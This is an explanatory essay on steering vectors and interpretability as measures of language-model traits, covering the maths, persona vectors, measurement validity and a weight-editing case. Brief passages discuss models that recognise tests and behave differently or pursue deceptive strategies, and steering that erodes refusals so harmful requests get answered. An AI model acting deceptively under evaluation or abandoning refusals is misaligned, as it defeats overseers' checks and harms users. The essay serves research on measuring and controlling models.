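# Steering vectors and circuit analysis as measures of what AI models do and value

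## What a measure of a model's behaviour or values has to do

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast quantity of writing rather than write its rules by hand, then adjust it further, often using human judgements of its answers. The result is a set of billions of numbers whose workings the developers mostly do not understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies those workings. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define the field's aim, understanding a model's decisions, as knowing enough about the mechanisms behind them to predict the model's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as better control.

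Steering vectors and circuit analysis yield numbers that some researchers hope to use to measure what a model does, and perhaps what it values. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity. Adding it while the model runs shifts the model's behaviour, for example towards or away from flattery. Circuit analysis searches for the small set of internal parts that produces a given behaviour. Developers already measure behaviour from the outside by asking a model questions and scoring its answers. Whether internal measurements improve on this depends on what those tests miss and what a measure can reasonably be expected to do.

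### From text to numbers and back

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, with thousands of entries in a large model. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network of artificial neurons, which works on each token separately. Each of these two parts computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received. The running total that builds up from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token.

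One can draw a vector with two entries as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with a length and a direction. An activation with 4,000 entries is an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions, where lengths and angles work in the same way. The dot product compares two arrows by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For (3, 1) and (2, 0) it is 3×2 + 1×0 = 6. It is positive when the arrows point roughly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point roughly opposite ways. If one arrow has length one, the dot product is the distance the other reaches along it, called the projection. For example, (0.6, 0.8) has length one, and the projection of (3, 1) along it is 3×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2.6.

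Dot products also turn activations back into words. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each result is a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the step as

P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x)ᵀ unemb(y)),

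where x is the text so far, y a candidate for the next token, emb(x) the final activation and unemb(y) the stored vector for y. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which makes the scores into probabilities. Suppose that the text is "He is the", that the final activation is (3, 1), and that the vocabulary holds only "king", with the stored vector (2, 0), and "queen", with (1, 1). The logits are 6 and 4, and "king" gets a probability of about 88%. Now add the vector (−2, 2) to the activation. It becomes (1, 3), the logits become 2 and 4, and "queen" has the 88%. A steering vector works on this principle, though researchers often add it at a middle layer, where the remaining layers go on transforming the result and so simple a sum no longer foretells the output.

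### Concepts as directions

To use directions for measurement, we need to know what each one stands for. Looking at single neurons is not enough, because researchers found that one neuron tends to respond to several kinds of input, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a university course page, describes the same difficulty in terms of angles. Each neuron is one axis of the space, so if every neuron carried its own concept, all concepts would lie at right angles to one another. In practice, the directions that seem to stand for concepts don't match single neurons and are not in general at right angles.

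The usual proposal is that a concept corresponds to a direction that can run across many neurons at once. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known slogan is an old result about word vectors: king − man + woman = queen. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the company that develops the Claude models, break the idea into two properties under the names "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". When several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors, and when a concept is present more strongly, its vector is longer. In symbols, an activation is

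x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

where each W is the direction for one concept and each x is its intensity. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a still barer version, in which the activation is just the sum of one vector per concept.

The "intensity" that a measure would report can mean different things for different concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes properties that come in degrees, such as loudness, from those that do not. For loudness, a longer vector may well mean a louder scene. For many other concepts, the length is closer to how strongly the text makes the concept relevant to predicting the next token. A dictionary entry on flattery could therefore give a high reading on a flattery direction even though the entry doesn't flatter anyone.

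*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts have approximately linear directions. The strong form is that all or the vast majority do. A researcher who wants to measure one trait needs only the weak form, provided that trait has such a direction. Lee and colleagues describe work by Park and others that separates the claim that a simple detector can measure a concept along a direction from the claim that adding a vector can modify the concept. Park's group proved that the two claims fit together under a suitable way of measuring angles, but only for the last layer. Elsewhere, people mostly assume the hypothesis is true. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used its name by December 2025, and a substantial fraction of the work they classified uses it as an assumption to justify the tools.

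One of those tools, the sparse autoencoder, finds directions without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its first half turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each remaining number by its own direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training penalises inaccurate copies and lists with too many non-zero numbers. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts where its number is high. The list has to be long because models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model more likely to write about the bridge.

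### Behaviour, disposition and value

Suppose a user shows a model a weak poem and asks whether it is good. If the model declines to flatter the user in a test, it has shown a behaviour, which is one kind of output under one set of conditions. If it declines in general, including with strangers and upset users, and in ordinary use as well as in tests, it has a disposition. The disposition may still be narrow, since the model might avoid flattery only because training left it with a habit of finding fault.

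A third model declines to flatter because it favours honesty. It behaves differently from the others in situations where flattery is not at stake. It admits its own mistakes, and when a user criticises a good poem, it disagrees, whereas the fault-finder would join in. A value here means a stable disposition to favour certain outcomes across many situations. This definition does not require feelings or consciousness, but it requires much more than a good score on a flattery test.

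Some evidence suggests that models have dispositions of their own. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five persona instructions (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored all 25 combinations. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. Some differences between models therefore persist when the instructions change, but they might reflect writing style as well as values.

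### What outward tests leave open

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers has to infer what produced them, and different causes can produce the same answer. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists some possible causes of a single compliant response: a stable representation of the relevant value, a rule of thumb that responds to signs of a test, a shortcut to reward, or a deceptive strategy.

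In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common way of training models to behave well, people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Naseem (2026) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of the field, that this improves surface behaviour but gives little insight into whether a model has internalised the desired values or learned to imitate them. This is more an argument about the training signal than an experimental finding, but it is sound. People rate the answers, so any inner process that produces the preferred answers earns the same reward.

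*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the difficulty a formal shape. Take two hypotheses about what drives a model, θ and θ′, and a fixed regime of tests. Let D be any record of behaviour that those tests could produce. If

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D,

then no rule for reading the records can tell the hypotheses apart, however many records one collects. This is close to true by definition. The sting is in what the equation leaves free: outside the tested situations, the two may diverge without limit.

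Testers can respond by widening their tests, since each new kind of test rules out some rival explanations. The case of the underrated poem, for example, distinguishes a fault-finder from an honest model without examining the model's internals, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* itself calls behavioural evaluation indispensable. But a model will meet more situations in use than anyone can test. Wider testing helps least with a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because it may recognise the added tests too.

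This is why researchers are interested in measuring models from the inside. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has worked on steering at Google DeepMind, said in an online discussion that alignment is a quantitative engineering problem and that steering vectors will improve control over models without making it perfect. On this view, developers should reduce the rate at which a model flatters or makes things up, as they would any other error rate, rather than wait for a proof that it is safe. The method is simple enough to encourage people to try it. Turner describes making a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations over pairs of contrasting prompts.

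A sceptic in the same discussion asked what exactly would improve, and compared with what. Training on human feedback already does well on average wherever people can judge the answers, so a new method has to show gains where they judge wrongly or where training never comes across the good behaviour. Turner later reported, with Mark Kurzeja, a "largely negative" result from steering Google's Gemini models, in which the method had stopped outperforming simpler baselines. He said Ryan Greenblatt's scepticism had predicted this better. The result counts against steering as a general way to improve a model, but the same vectors could still be useful for measurement, because a vector might be poor at changing a model's behaviour and still be a reasonable measure of it. The reverse is also possible, and Turner's claim was about changing behaviour, not measuring it.

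### Four tests of a measure

Nobody can measure honesty or skill at reasoning directly, as they can measure a person's height with a ruler. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, they infer it from indicators that they can observe. People infer temperature in a similar way, from a column of mercury, and the reasons for trusting that column took a long time to establish.

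**Reliability** is whether a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it under reasonable variations. A thermometer that shows 20, 26 and 17 degrees in the same glass of water is useless, even if it does respond to temperature. Reliability is a concern with language models because they usually pick their words partly at random. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, choose emojis for tweets five times, with identical settings and little randomness. The five answers differed on more than half of the queries, although both models were highly consistent on a mathematics task. Choosing an emoji is very different from expressing a value, and newer models may be more consistent, but the result suggests that a single run is not enough to establish a model's preference.

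A measure is **valid** if it tracks the thing it is named after. Early thermometers were open to the air, so their columns moved with air pressure as well as heat. Repeated readings would have agreed while the pressure was steady, so their consistency would not have revealed the problem. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, sets the demanding standard that changes in the attribute must cause changes in the measurement. When that can't be shown, one can still check correlations. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of language-model benchmarks, describes the two usual checks: a test should agree with other tests of similar things and should not agree with tests of different things. For example, a measure of flattery should rise and fall with independent ratings of flattery and should not rise when a reply is merely polite.

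A measure can give a weak reading because researchers chose the wrong concept, even when the model represents the information they are looking for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nanda and others used linear probes, simple detectors that learn a direction from labelled examples, to try to read the state of the board from the activations of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

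**Identifiability** is whether the available evidence singles out one internal explanation among its rivals. A thermometer can correctly and repeatably show that a patient's temperature is 39 degrees, but that reading fits both influenza and heatstroke, which call for different treatment. Looking inside a model supplies more evidence, which may rule out some rivals, but it does not remove the problem of θ and θ′. Two accounts of the inner workings can fit the same internal measurements, just as two accounts of a model's motives can fit the same answers.

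**Coverage** is whether a measure takes in everything in the model that could produce the behaviour in question. An accurate thermometer in the living room won't warn of a fire in the attic. *Measuring what Matters* describes a related idea for benchmarks, content validity, which is whether a test's content represents all the important aspects of what it measures. Measures of a model's internals can fall far short of full coverage. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder that found 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, but the autoencoder had found no features for those. In a note, Chris Olah guessed from this that the true number of features was at least a hundred times larger, with most too rare for the method to detect, and compared them to dark matter. He offered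 this rough guess as a preliminary thought. If it is anywhere near right, a search that finds no feature for deception would have covered perhaps one per cent of the places where one could be.

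## How steering vectors are made and applied

To make a steering vector for flattery, a researcher writes pairs of texts, one in which the model praises a weak poem and one in which it gives a frank opinion of the same poem. She runs both through the model and records the activation at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over the tokens of the reply. She then subtracts one activation from the other. This mostly cancels whatever the two texts share, such as the subject of the poem, because it should affect both activations in much the same way. Averaging the differences over many pairs reduces the influence of anything peculiar to one pair.

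Write x⁺ᵢ for the activation from the flattering text of pair i and x⁻ᵢ for the activation from the frank one. With n pairs, the steering vector is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ).

Averaging each group first and then subtracting the averages gives the same vector, which is why researchers call the method difference of means. To steer, the researcher leaves the model's weights (the stored numbers that training produced) as they are. While the model runs, she changes the activation x at the chosen layer to

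x′ = x + αv,

where α is the steering strength. The later layers then work on x′ instead of x. A negative α pushes the model away from flattery.

Suppose that activations have only three entries and that there are two pairs of texts. The flattering texts produce the activations (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1), and the frank ones produce (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1). The differences are (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 2), and their average is v = (2, 0, 1). The second entry of v is 0 because that entry was 1 for all four texts. A new text then produces the activation (1, 2, 1). The length of v is √5, so the projection of this activation along v is (1×2 + 2×0 + 1×1)/√5 = 3/√5, or about 1.34. Adding 0.5v gives (2, 2, 1.5), which leaves the second entry unchanged and raises the projection to 5.5/√5, or about 2.46.

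The subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If the flattering replies are all longer than the frank ones, v will point partly towards length.

Activation addition (Turner et al., 2023), representation engineering (Zou et al., 2023) and contrastive activation addition (Rimsky et al., 2024) all use the formula x + αv when the model runs, as Heyman and Vandeputte point out in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). They differ in the prompts used to make the vectors. Zou and colleagues, for example, contrasted prompts that ask the model to express a trait with prompts that ask it to suppress that trait.

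Researchers still use contrastive activation addition much as described above. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, used it to give models personalities. For each trait, such as conscientiousness, they used 200 pairs contrasting high and low levels, and scaled the resulting vector to length one. To build a personality with several traits, they added the vectors for high traits and subtracted those for low ones.

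### Other ways to find a direction

Averaging gives every pair equal weight. Some researchers instead take the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction of length one that makes the sum of their squared projections as large as possible. In the example it is about (0.85, 0, 0.53), while v scaled to length one is (0.89, 0, 0.45). The component is closer than v to the second pair's difference because that difference is longer and squaring gives it extra weight. Textbook versions of the method subtract the average difference first, which here would remove what the two pairs have in common and leave (0, 0, 1), the direction in which they disagree. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which of the two opposite directions corresponds to flattery.

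Researchers can also train a linear probe to distinguish activations for flattering text from those for frank text, then use the direction it learns as a steering vector. The direction that best separates the two groups may not be the one that most affects the model's output.

Gradient-trained vectors aim at the output itself. The researcher collects replies that show the desired behaviour, adds a trial vector while the model reads them, and computes how a small change to each entry of the vector would alter the probability of those replies. She adjusts the vector accordingly and repeats. In symbols, training looks for the v that maximises

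Σ log P(y | x, v),

where x is a prompt, y the desired reply to it, and the sum runs over all the examples. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to use that direction when nobody is steering it.

A researcher with a sparse autoencoder can skip the pairs and add the direction of a feature the autoencoder has already learned, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from a few features at a time, so its training doesn't involve a target behaviour. This method only works if a relevant feature exists and is labelled correctly. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, tried to build vectors from a few words describing the behaviour, by reversing a tool that translates activations into words the model is likely to say. In this one-person experiment, run on a laptop with the small model Qwen3-1.7B,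 the vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals but were brittle for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture.

Sometimes the aim is to take a direction out. If u is the steering vector scaled to length one, the formula is

x′ = x − (u·x)u.

Removing the direction v from the activation (1, 2, 1) subtracts 0.6 times (2, 0, 1) and leaves (−0.2, 2, 0.4), which has zero projection along v. Removal doesn't require choosing a strength, because it subtracts exactly the amount of the direction that is present, and an activation with none of it stays the same. Adding a flattery vector tests whether the direction is enough to produce flattery, while removing it tests whether the model can still flatter without it.

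### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Researchers mostly choose the layer by trying several. A common reason for choosing a middle layer is that early layers don't yet represent what the text is about, while the last ones leave little computation for the vector to influence. Li and colleagues steered eight layers at once in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the 8th to the 15th of 32, and used the same relative depth in other models.

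The strength is also usually chosen by trial and error. If it is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the text turns to nonsense. Li and colleagues used 1.0 in their main experiments and 4.0 on larger models that reason at length before answering, where they wanted effects large enough to measure. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the vector's length and how many layers were steered. In the worked example, adding 0.5v is the same as adding about 1.12 times v rescaled to length one, so two papers can report different strengths for the same change. Steering eight layers instead of one also means adding a vector eight times.

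One way around this is to set the strength by its effect. Li and colleagues adjusted it until a steered personality came across as strongly on harmless prompts as one produced by instructions. The two methods still had very different effects when Llama-3.1-8B was given harmful requests. With a personality high in conscientiousness and agreeableness, 3.8% of its replies were unsafe when instructions produced the personality and 81.8% when steering did. Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which is that the conscientiousness vector in this model points away from the direction associated with refusing requests. Gemma-3-27B and the two Qwen3.5 models in the study were less vulnerable to steering than to instructions.

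Increasing a vector's strength may also change the kind of effect it has. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He deliberately trained the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show that difference-of-means vectors behave the same way, but it is a reason to test a vector at the strength you plan to use.

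The clearest improvement on early steering methods has been in choosing which tokens to steer. Early methods add the vector either at one token or at every token with the same strength, and they often work less well than telling the model what to do. To find out why, Heyman and Vandeputte studied how an instruction changes the activations. They had a model write a reply under an instruction to show some trait, then ran the same reply through the model twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt alone. The difference in activations at each token is the instruction's effect there. For flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others.

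Their replacement lets the strength depend on the activation:

x′ = x + α λ(x) v, with λ(x) = max(0, w·x + b).

Here w is a second vector that detects where to apply a push, and the number b sets the threshold. Where w·x + b is negative, the model runs unchanged. Training adjusts w, b and v together, either to reproduce the pushes from the instruction or to make the instructed reply more probable. Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially among replies that stayed coherent, and compared favourably with instructions on two of them.

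### A weight edit explained as steering

Researchers can also steer a model by changing its weights. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes briefly training two copies of a model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. This gives a direction in weight space that researchers can permanently add to the model. In the paper's experiments, this often generalised further than steering activations.

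In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had improved the math performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model thousands of times smaller, without any training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the standard MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi's group presented this as one model natively editing another's weights. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that their summary encourages readers to think Astra worked from the raw weights alone, when it wrote Python programs to make the edits. *Self-WSP* (2026), a study in which the small Qwen model edits itself, notes that Astra's most effective edit removes a direction computed from activations.

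*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) illustrates the procedure with Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tends to get stuck repeating the same lines. On MATH-500, 93% of the model's answers hit the length limit before reaching a result. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a productive piece of reasoning with a looping version of it. The difference between the two groups' mean activations at one layer, scaled to length one, gave a loop direction u.

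Astra then built the correction into two layers, the 15th and the 19th. In each layer, the small network of neurons ends by adding Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ to the residual stream, where hⱼ is the activity of neuron j at the current token and wⱼ is a fixed vector stored in the weights. Astra replaced some of these vectors with

wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u.

At α = 1 the neuron no longer adds anything along u. At α = 6, a neuron that used to add 2 units along u adds −10. Summed over the edited neurons, the change to the residual stream at each token is

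−α [Σⱼ hⱼ(u·wⱼ)] u.

The term in brackets is a single number, the amount those neurons were about to add along u. The edit therefore moves every activation along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on what the model is computing at that moment.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make that argument in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. They classify the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering, in which the steering strength is a linear function of the current activations. They think Astra acted like a clever researcher who combined known steering techniques with synthetic data. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, similarly thinks the ability probably came from training on people's earlier experiments.

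The algebra shows that the edit has the form of steering, and experiments give good evidence that the loop direction accounts for the gain. On practice problems, removing the loop direction from all the neurons in the two layers raised Qwen's accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it to 12.5%. The final version, with α = 6 on only 64 neurons per layer, reached 55%. Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to improve on Astra's edit. They kept the direction and trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength of the steering at each token, much as w does in Heyman and Vandeputte's formula.

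They also report that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own output. Barry found a smaller gap. He recomputed the best strengths for each direction separately and reached 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with one from Qwen's own output. The advantage of the synthetic texts may therefore depend partly on the choice of strengths.

Reading the edit as steering suggests that Qwen's score jumped because the model had stopped looping. The test results alone might have led someone to conclude that it had learned mathematics. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, and Astra failed to meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Here a steering vector helps explain a change that someone else made to a model. This case was easy because Astra had built the edit around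 one direction and Takehi's group had published its full logs. Ordinary training changes a model in many directions at once and leaves no record of what each one is for.

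## The numbers a steering vector yields

Researchers can get a number from a steering vector in two ways. They can run the model without steering it and compute how far its activations point along the vector, which gives a reading of what the model is doing on that text. Or they can add the vector to the activations and record how the model's behaviour changes. This intervention shows how the model responds to a push it would never receive in ordinary use, so a model that becomes cruel under a small push might never be cruel without one.

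### Reading a trait from the activations

The reading is the projection. For an activation x and a steering vector v it is

p(x) = (x·v)/‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Researchers often average it over all the tokens of a reply. The claim behind the number is that the further a model's activations point along the flattery vector, the more flattering its reply is.

This reading is useful only when the model is not being steered. Adding αv at the same layer directly raises the reading by α‖v‖, regardless of its effect on later layers, so a high reading there confirms only that the researcher added the vector.

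Much recent work on reading traits uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Chen and colleagues set out the procedure in 2025, and Heyman and Vandeputte describe its steps in their later work that reused it. For each trait, the procedure generates 20 questions for building the vector, 20 more for testing it, five instructions that elicit the trait and five that elicit its opposite. The model answers each building question ten times under each instruction, which produces 1,000 replies for the trait and 1,000 for its opposite. A second language model, the judge, scores the replies, and researchers discard those that don't show what the instruction asked for. The persona vector is the difference of means between the two sets of remaining replies.

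In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether such a reading tracks behaviour when a model has to make a decision. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions. Then they had the model play six economic games. In the Dictator Game, for example, it receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. For each reply, they recorded the projection, a judge's rating of the reply's altruism from 0 to 100, and the model's choice.

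The study sampled 50 replies per game under each of eleven conditions: five altruistic instructions, five selfish ones and none. The altruistic instructions raised both the ratings and the projections, and games in which they produced higher ratings also produced higher projections. This is fair evidence that the projection carries over from moral dilemmas to games, but weaker evidence that it measures altruism. The vector came from a contrast between altruistic and selfish instructions, so the projection may partly reflect that the model was told to be kind.

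The readings hardly distinguished a model with selfish instructions from one with no instructions. Both had negative projections. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in activation space.

Researchers can also train a detector on internal readings. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), a team led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan located 512 concepts inside open models, including fears, moods and places. Finding one took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor. The team published the work in *Science* in February 2026. Its preprint, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), reports that predictors built on these internal representations detected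 hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that evaluated the output directly.

That result favours using a model's internals, at least for these two kinds of content. Some of the advantage may come from training on labelled examples, which also teaches the predictor the labellers' conventions, while a general-purpose judge has to infer them. The predictor's task is also easier than measuring a trait, because it only has to sort texts into two groups and the labelled examples teach it where to draw the line. A researcher measuring how altruistic a model is has to interpret the number itself.

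### No natural zero and no common unit

In the previous section's worked example, the projections of the flattering texts average 2.46 and those of the frank texts average 0.22, so even the frank texts have a slightly positive average. The new text's projection of 1.34 is exactly halfway between the two averages, but someone who took zero to be neutral would have called the text flattering.

A projection of zero means that the activation is at right angles to the vector, which needn't correspond to a neutral reply. Activations share a large component that is unrelated to the trait. Subtracting one group from the other removes this component from the vector, but it remains in every activation the researcher later measures and shifts all the projections by the same amount. So the negative projections in the games do not by themselves show that Qwen is selfish by default.

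One remedy is to rescale the readings so that the frank texts average 0 and the flattering ones average 1:

(p − p_frank)/(p_flattering − p_frank).

The new text then scores 0.5. This number is easier to interpret, but only relative to the texts the researcher wrote. If the researcher had written milder examples of flattery, the same text would have scored higher.

The lack of a zero point matters less when researchers compare the same model before and after training. Suppose further training raises a model's average projection on the same texts from 1.3 to 1.9. Subtracting one from the other cancels the part common to both, as long as training didn't change that part. It may have, so researchers should also check how far the activations moved along random directions, and how much the projection changes after training on harmless material.

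The unit is arbitrary too, because two reasonable conventions give different numbers for the same activation. Sun and Zhang do not divide by the vector's length, so by their formula the new text would score 3 instead of 1.34. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) scales every vector to length one and uses whichever of v and −v gives readings that correlate positively with the labels.

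The meaning of a steering strength also depends on how the vector is scaled. In the games, a strength of 3 means three times the average gap between altruistic and selfish replies. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, scales its vectors to length one, so a strength of 3 there means three units of length, however wide the gap between the groups.

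Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far an instruction to show a trait moves the activations and found that the distance grows in the later layers. A push of fixed length may therefore be large at an early layer and small at a late one. Dividing the projection by the length of the activation gives the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering vector, which lies between −1 and 1. But the cosine also falls when something unrelated makes the activation longer. If the second entry of the new text's activation, (1, 2, 1), rises to 4, the projection along the steering vector (2, 0, 1) stays the same, while the cosine drops from 0.55 to 0.32.

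### How much a push changes behaviour

Steerability is the change in a behaviour score per unit of steering strength:

S = (s(α) − s(0))/α,

where s(α) is the average score at strength α. It claims to measure how readily the model takes on a trait. In the Dictator Game, Sun and Zhang's model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 at a strength of 3, or about $13 more per unit. As an average, this figure hides any variation between inputs.

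The $13 figure applies only to steering strengths from 0 to 3. A single slope can't describe the model's behaviour over a wider range, because the behaviour did not change in a straight line. A mild push away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish, as expected, but at strengths below −2 it began to offer more money in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. Large pushes in either direction also damaged the replies. The stated reasoning stopped matching the final choice, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

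The result also depends on which behaviour the researcher scores. In the Apology Game, the model decides how much to pay a player whom it has cost $100. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, the model's altruism ratings tripled, but the amount it offered rose by only 50%. Sun and Zhang also made a vector for forgiveness, with which ratings and choices sometimes moved in opposite directions. In a game where the model could send money to a player who had betrayed it, strong steering made it write at length about rebuilding confidence while favouring a cautious sum of around $30. The judge rated this as highly forgiving, although the model's choices were less forgiving than without steering.

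Forgiveness has a positive steerability in this game when measured by the ratings and a negative one when measured by the money. The money isn't a perfect measure of forgiveness either, since a person can forgive someone and still be careful about lending to them. But someone who reads only what the model writes would conclude that the vector had worked. Sun and Zhang note that the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the replies both for building the vectors and for testing them, which could introduce shared biases.

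Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied persona vectors to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover clinical conversation, general personality, elementary teaching and work as an AI agent. For each one they took the judge's score without steering, B, and the average gain from steering,

Δ = average over layers of [s(2.5) − s(0)].

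This is the numerator of the steerability formula, with the strength fixed at 2.5. They call a trait natural if B is at least 70 out of 100 and Δ is at most 10, and steerable if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10. They call it intractable if it starts low and barely moves, or if the procedure produces no usable vector.

The paper reports 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one intractable one in Qwen3-8B. In gpt-oss-20b it reports 18, 29 and 5, excluding "evil", for which the usual method did not produce a vector. General personality traits gained 21 points on average in Qwen3-8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b. The nine traits of AI agents, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models and gained less than 4 points.

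Part of that contrast comes from the scale. A trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points, however strongly the model responds. Small gains on natural traits therefore do not show that the model resists further steering.

As an outside check on the audit, a psychologist who had not seen the results marked each of the 17 clinical traits as desirable or undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable ones were, so 16 of the 17 matched. This is good evidence that the audit identified the models' defaults correctly. But the defaults depend mainly on B, an ordinary score of the model's answers without steering, so the match supports the judge more than the vectors.

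The trait "evil" shows how much a result can depend on the procedure. When the instructions contained the word, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples, so Zeng and colleagues had nothing to contrast with the good ones. They then made a vector from a further-trained version of the model, and it steered the original model when they added it. The original model therefore already had a direction for this trait, which the first procedure could not find.

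The units problem also affects comparisons between models. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* reports that newer and larger models are more steerable. To test this, researchers have to choose a steering strength for each model, but they have no shared unit for making those strengths equal.

### The strength at which a choice flips

A researcher can look for the smallest steering strength at which a model's preference between two options changes. In the first section's example, the model gave "king" a logit of 6 and "queen" a logit of 4 after the text "He is the". Adding α times the vector (−2, 2) changes the logit of "king" to 6 − 4α and leaves "queen" at 4. The two logits are equal at α = 0.5, and "queen" is more likely at any larger α.

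It is tempting to read this flip strength as a measure of how firmly the model holds its first choice. But it is a ratio:

α* = (initial lead)/(loss of lead per unit of strength),

which here is 2/4. A model with twice the lead would flip at the same strength if the vector were twice as effective on it. An early flip can therefore mean a weak preference or an effective vector. In a real model, the layers above the push can also bend the line, so that the choice flips back at a higher strength, or the text can fall apart before any flip occurs.

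Flips can also distort steerability scores. Among Sun and Zhang's games, altruism ratings rose fastest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. They attribute this largely to the game having only two options. The judge rates any defection as unaltruistic, so the average rises as more replies switch to cooperation. In a game with a hundred possible sums, the same steering would produce a gradual change.

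### Changes nobody asked for

A vector meant to reduce flattery may also make a model worse at law or physics. The simplest measure of this takes m behaviours that the researcher did not mean to change, scores each before and after steering, and averages the size of the changes:

U = (1/m) Σ |y′ᵦ − yᵦ|.

Here yᵦ is the score for behaviour b without steering and y′ᵦ is the score with it. The measure uses the size of each change and ignores its sign, so a gain in one behaviour can't cancel out a loss in another. This also suits behaviours with no agreed right direction, such as how often a model sides with left-leaning opinions.

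Siu and colleagues call such changes entanglement. They steered Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with five methods, targeting bias, hallucination and the refusal of harmful requests. They also tested ten other behaviours, including flattery, expert reasoning, moral judgement and political views. No method was best in every case. The success of steering and its side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target, and poor combinations caused severe side effects.

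Their measure of success, effectiveness, is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

(y′ − y)/(1 − y), averaged over the targets.

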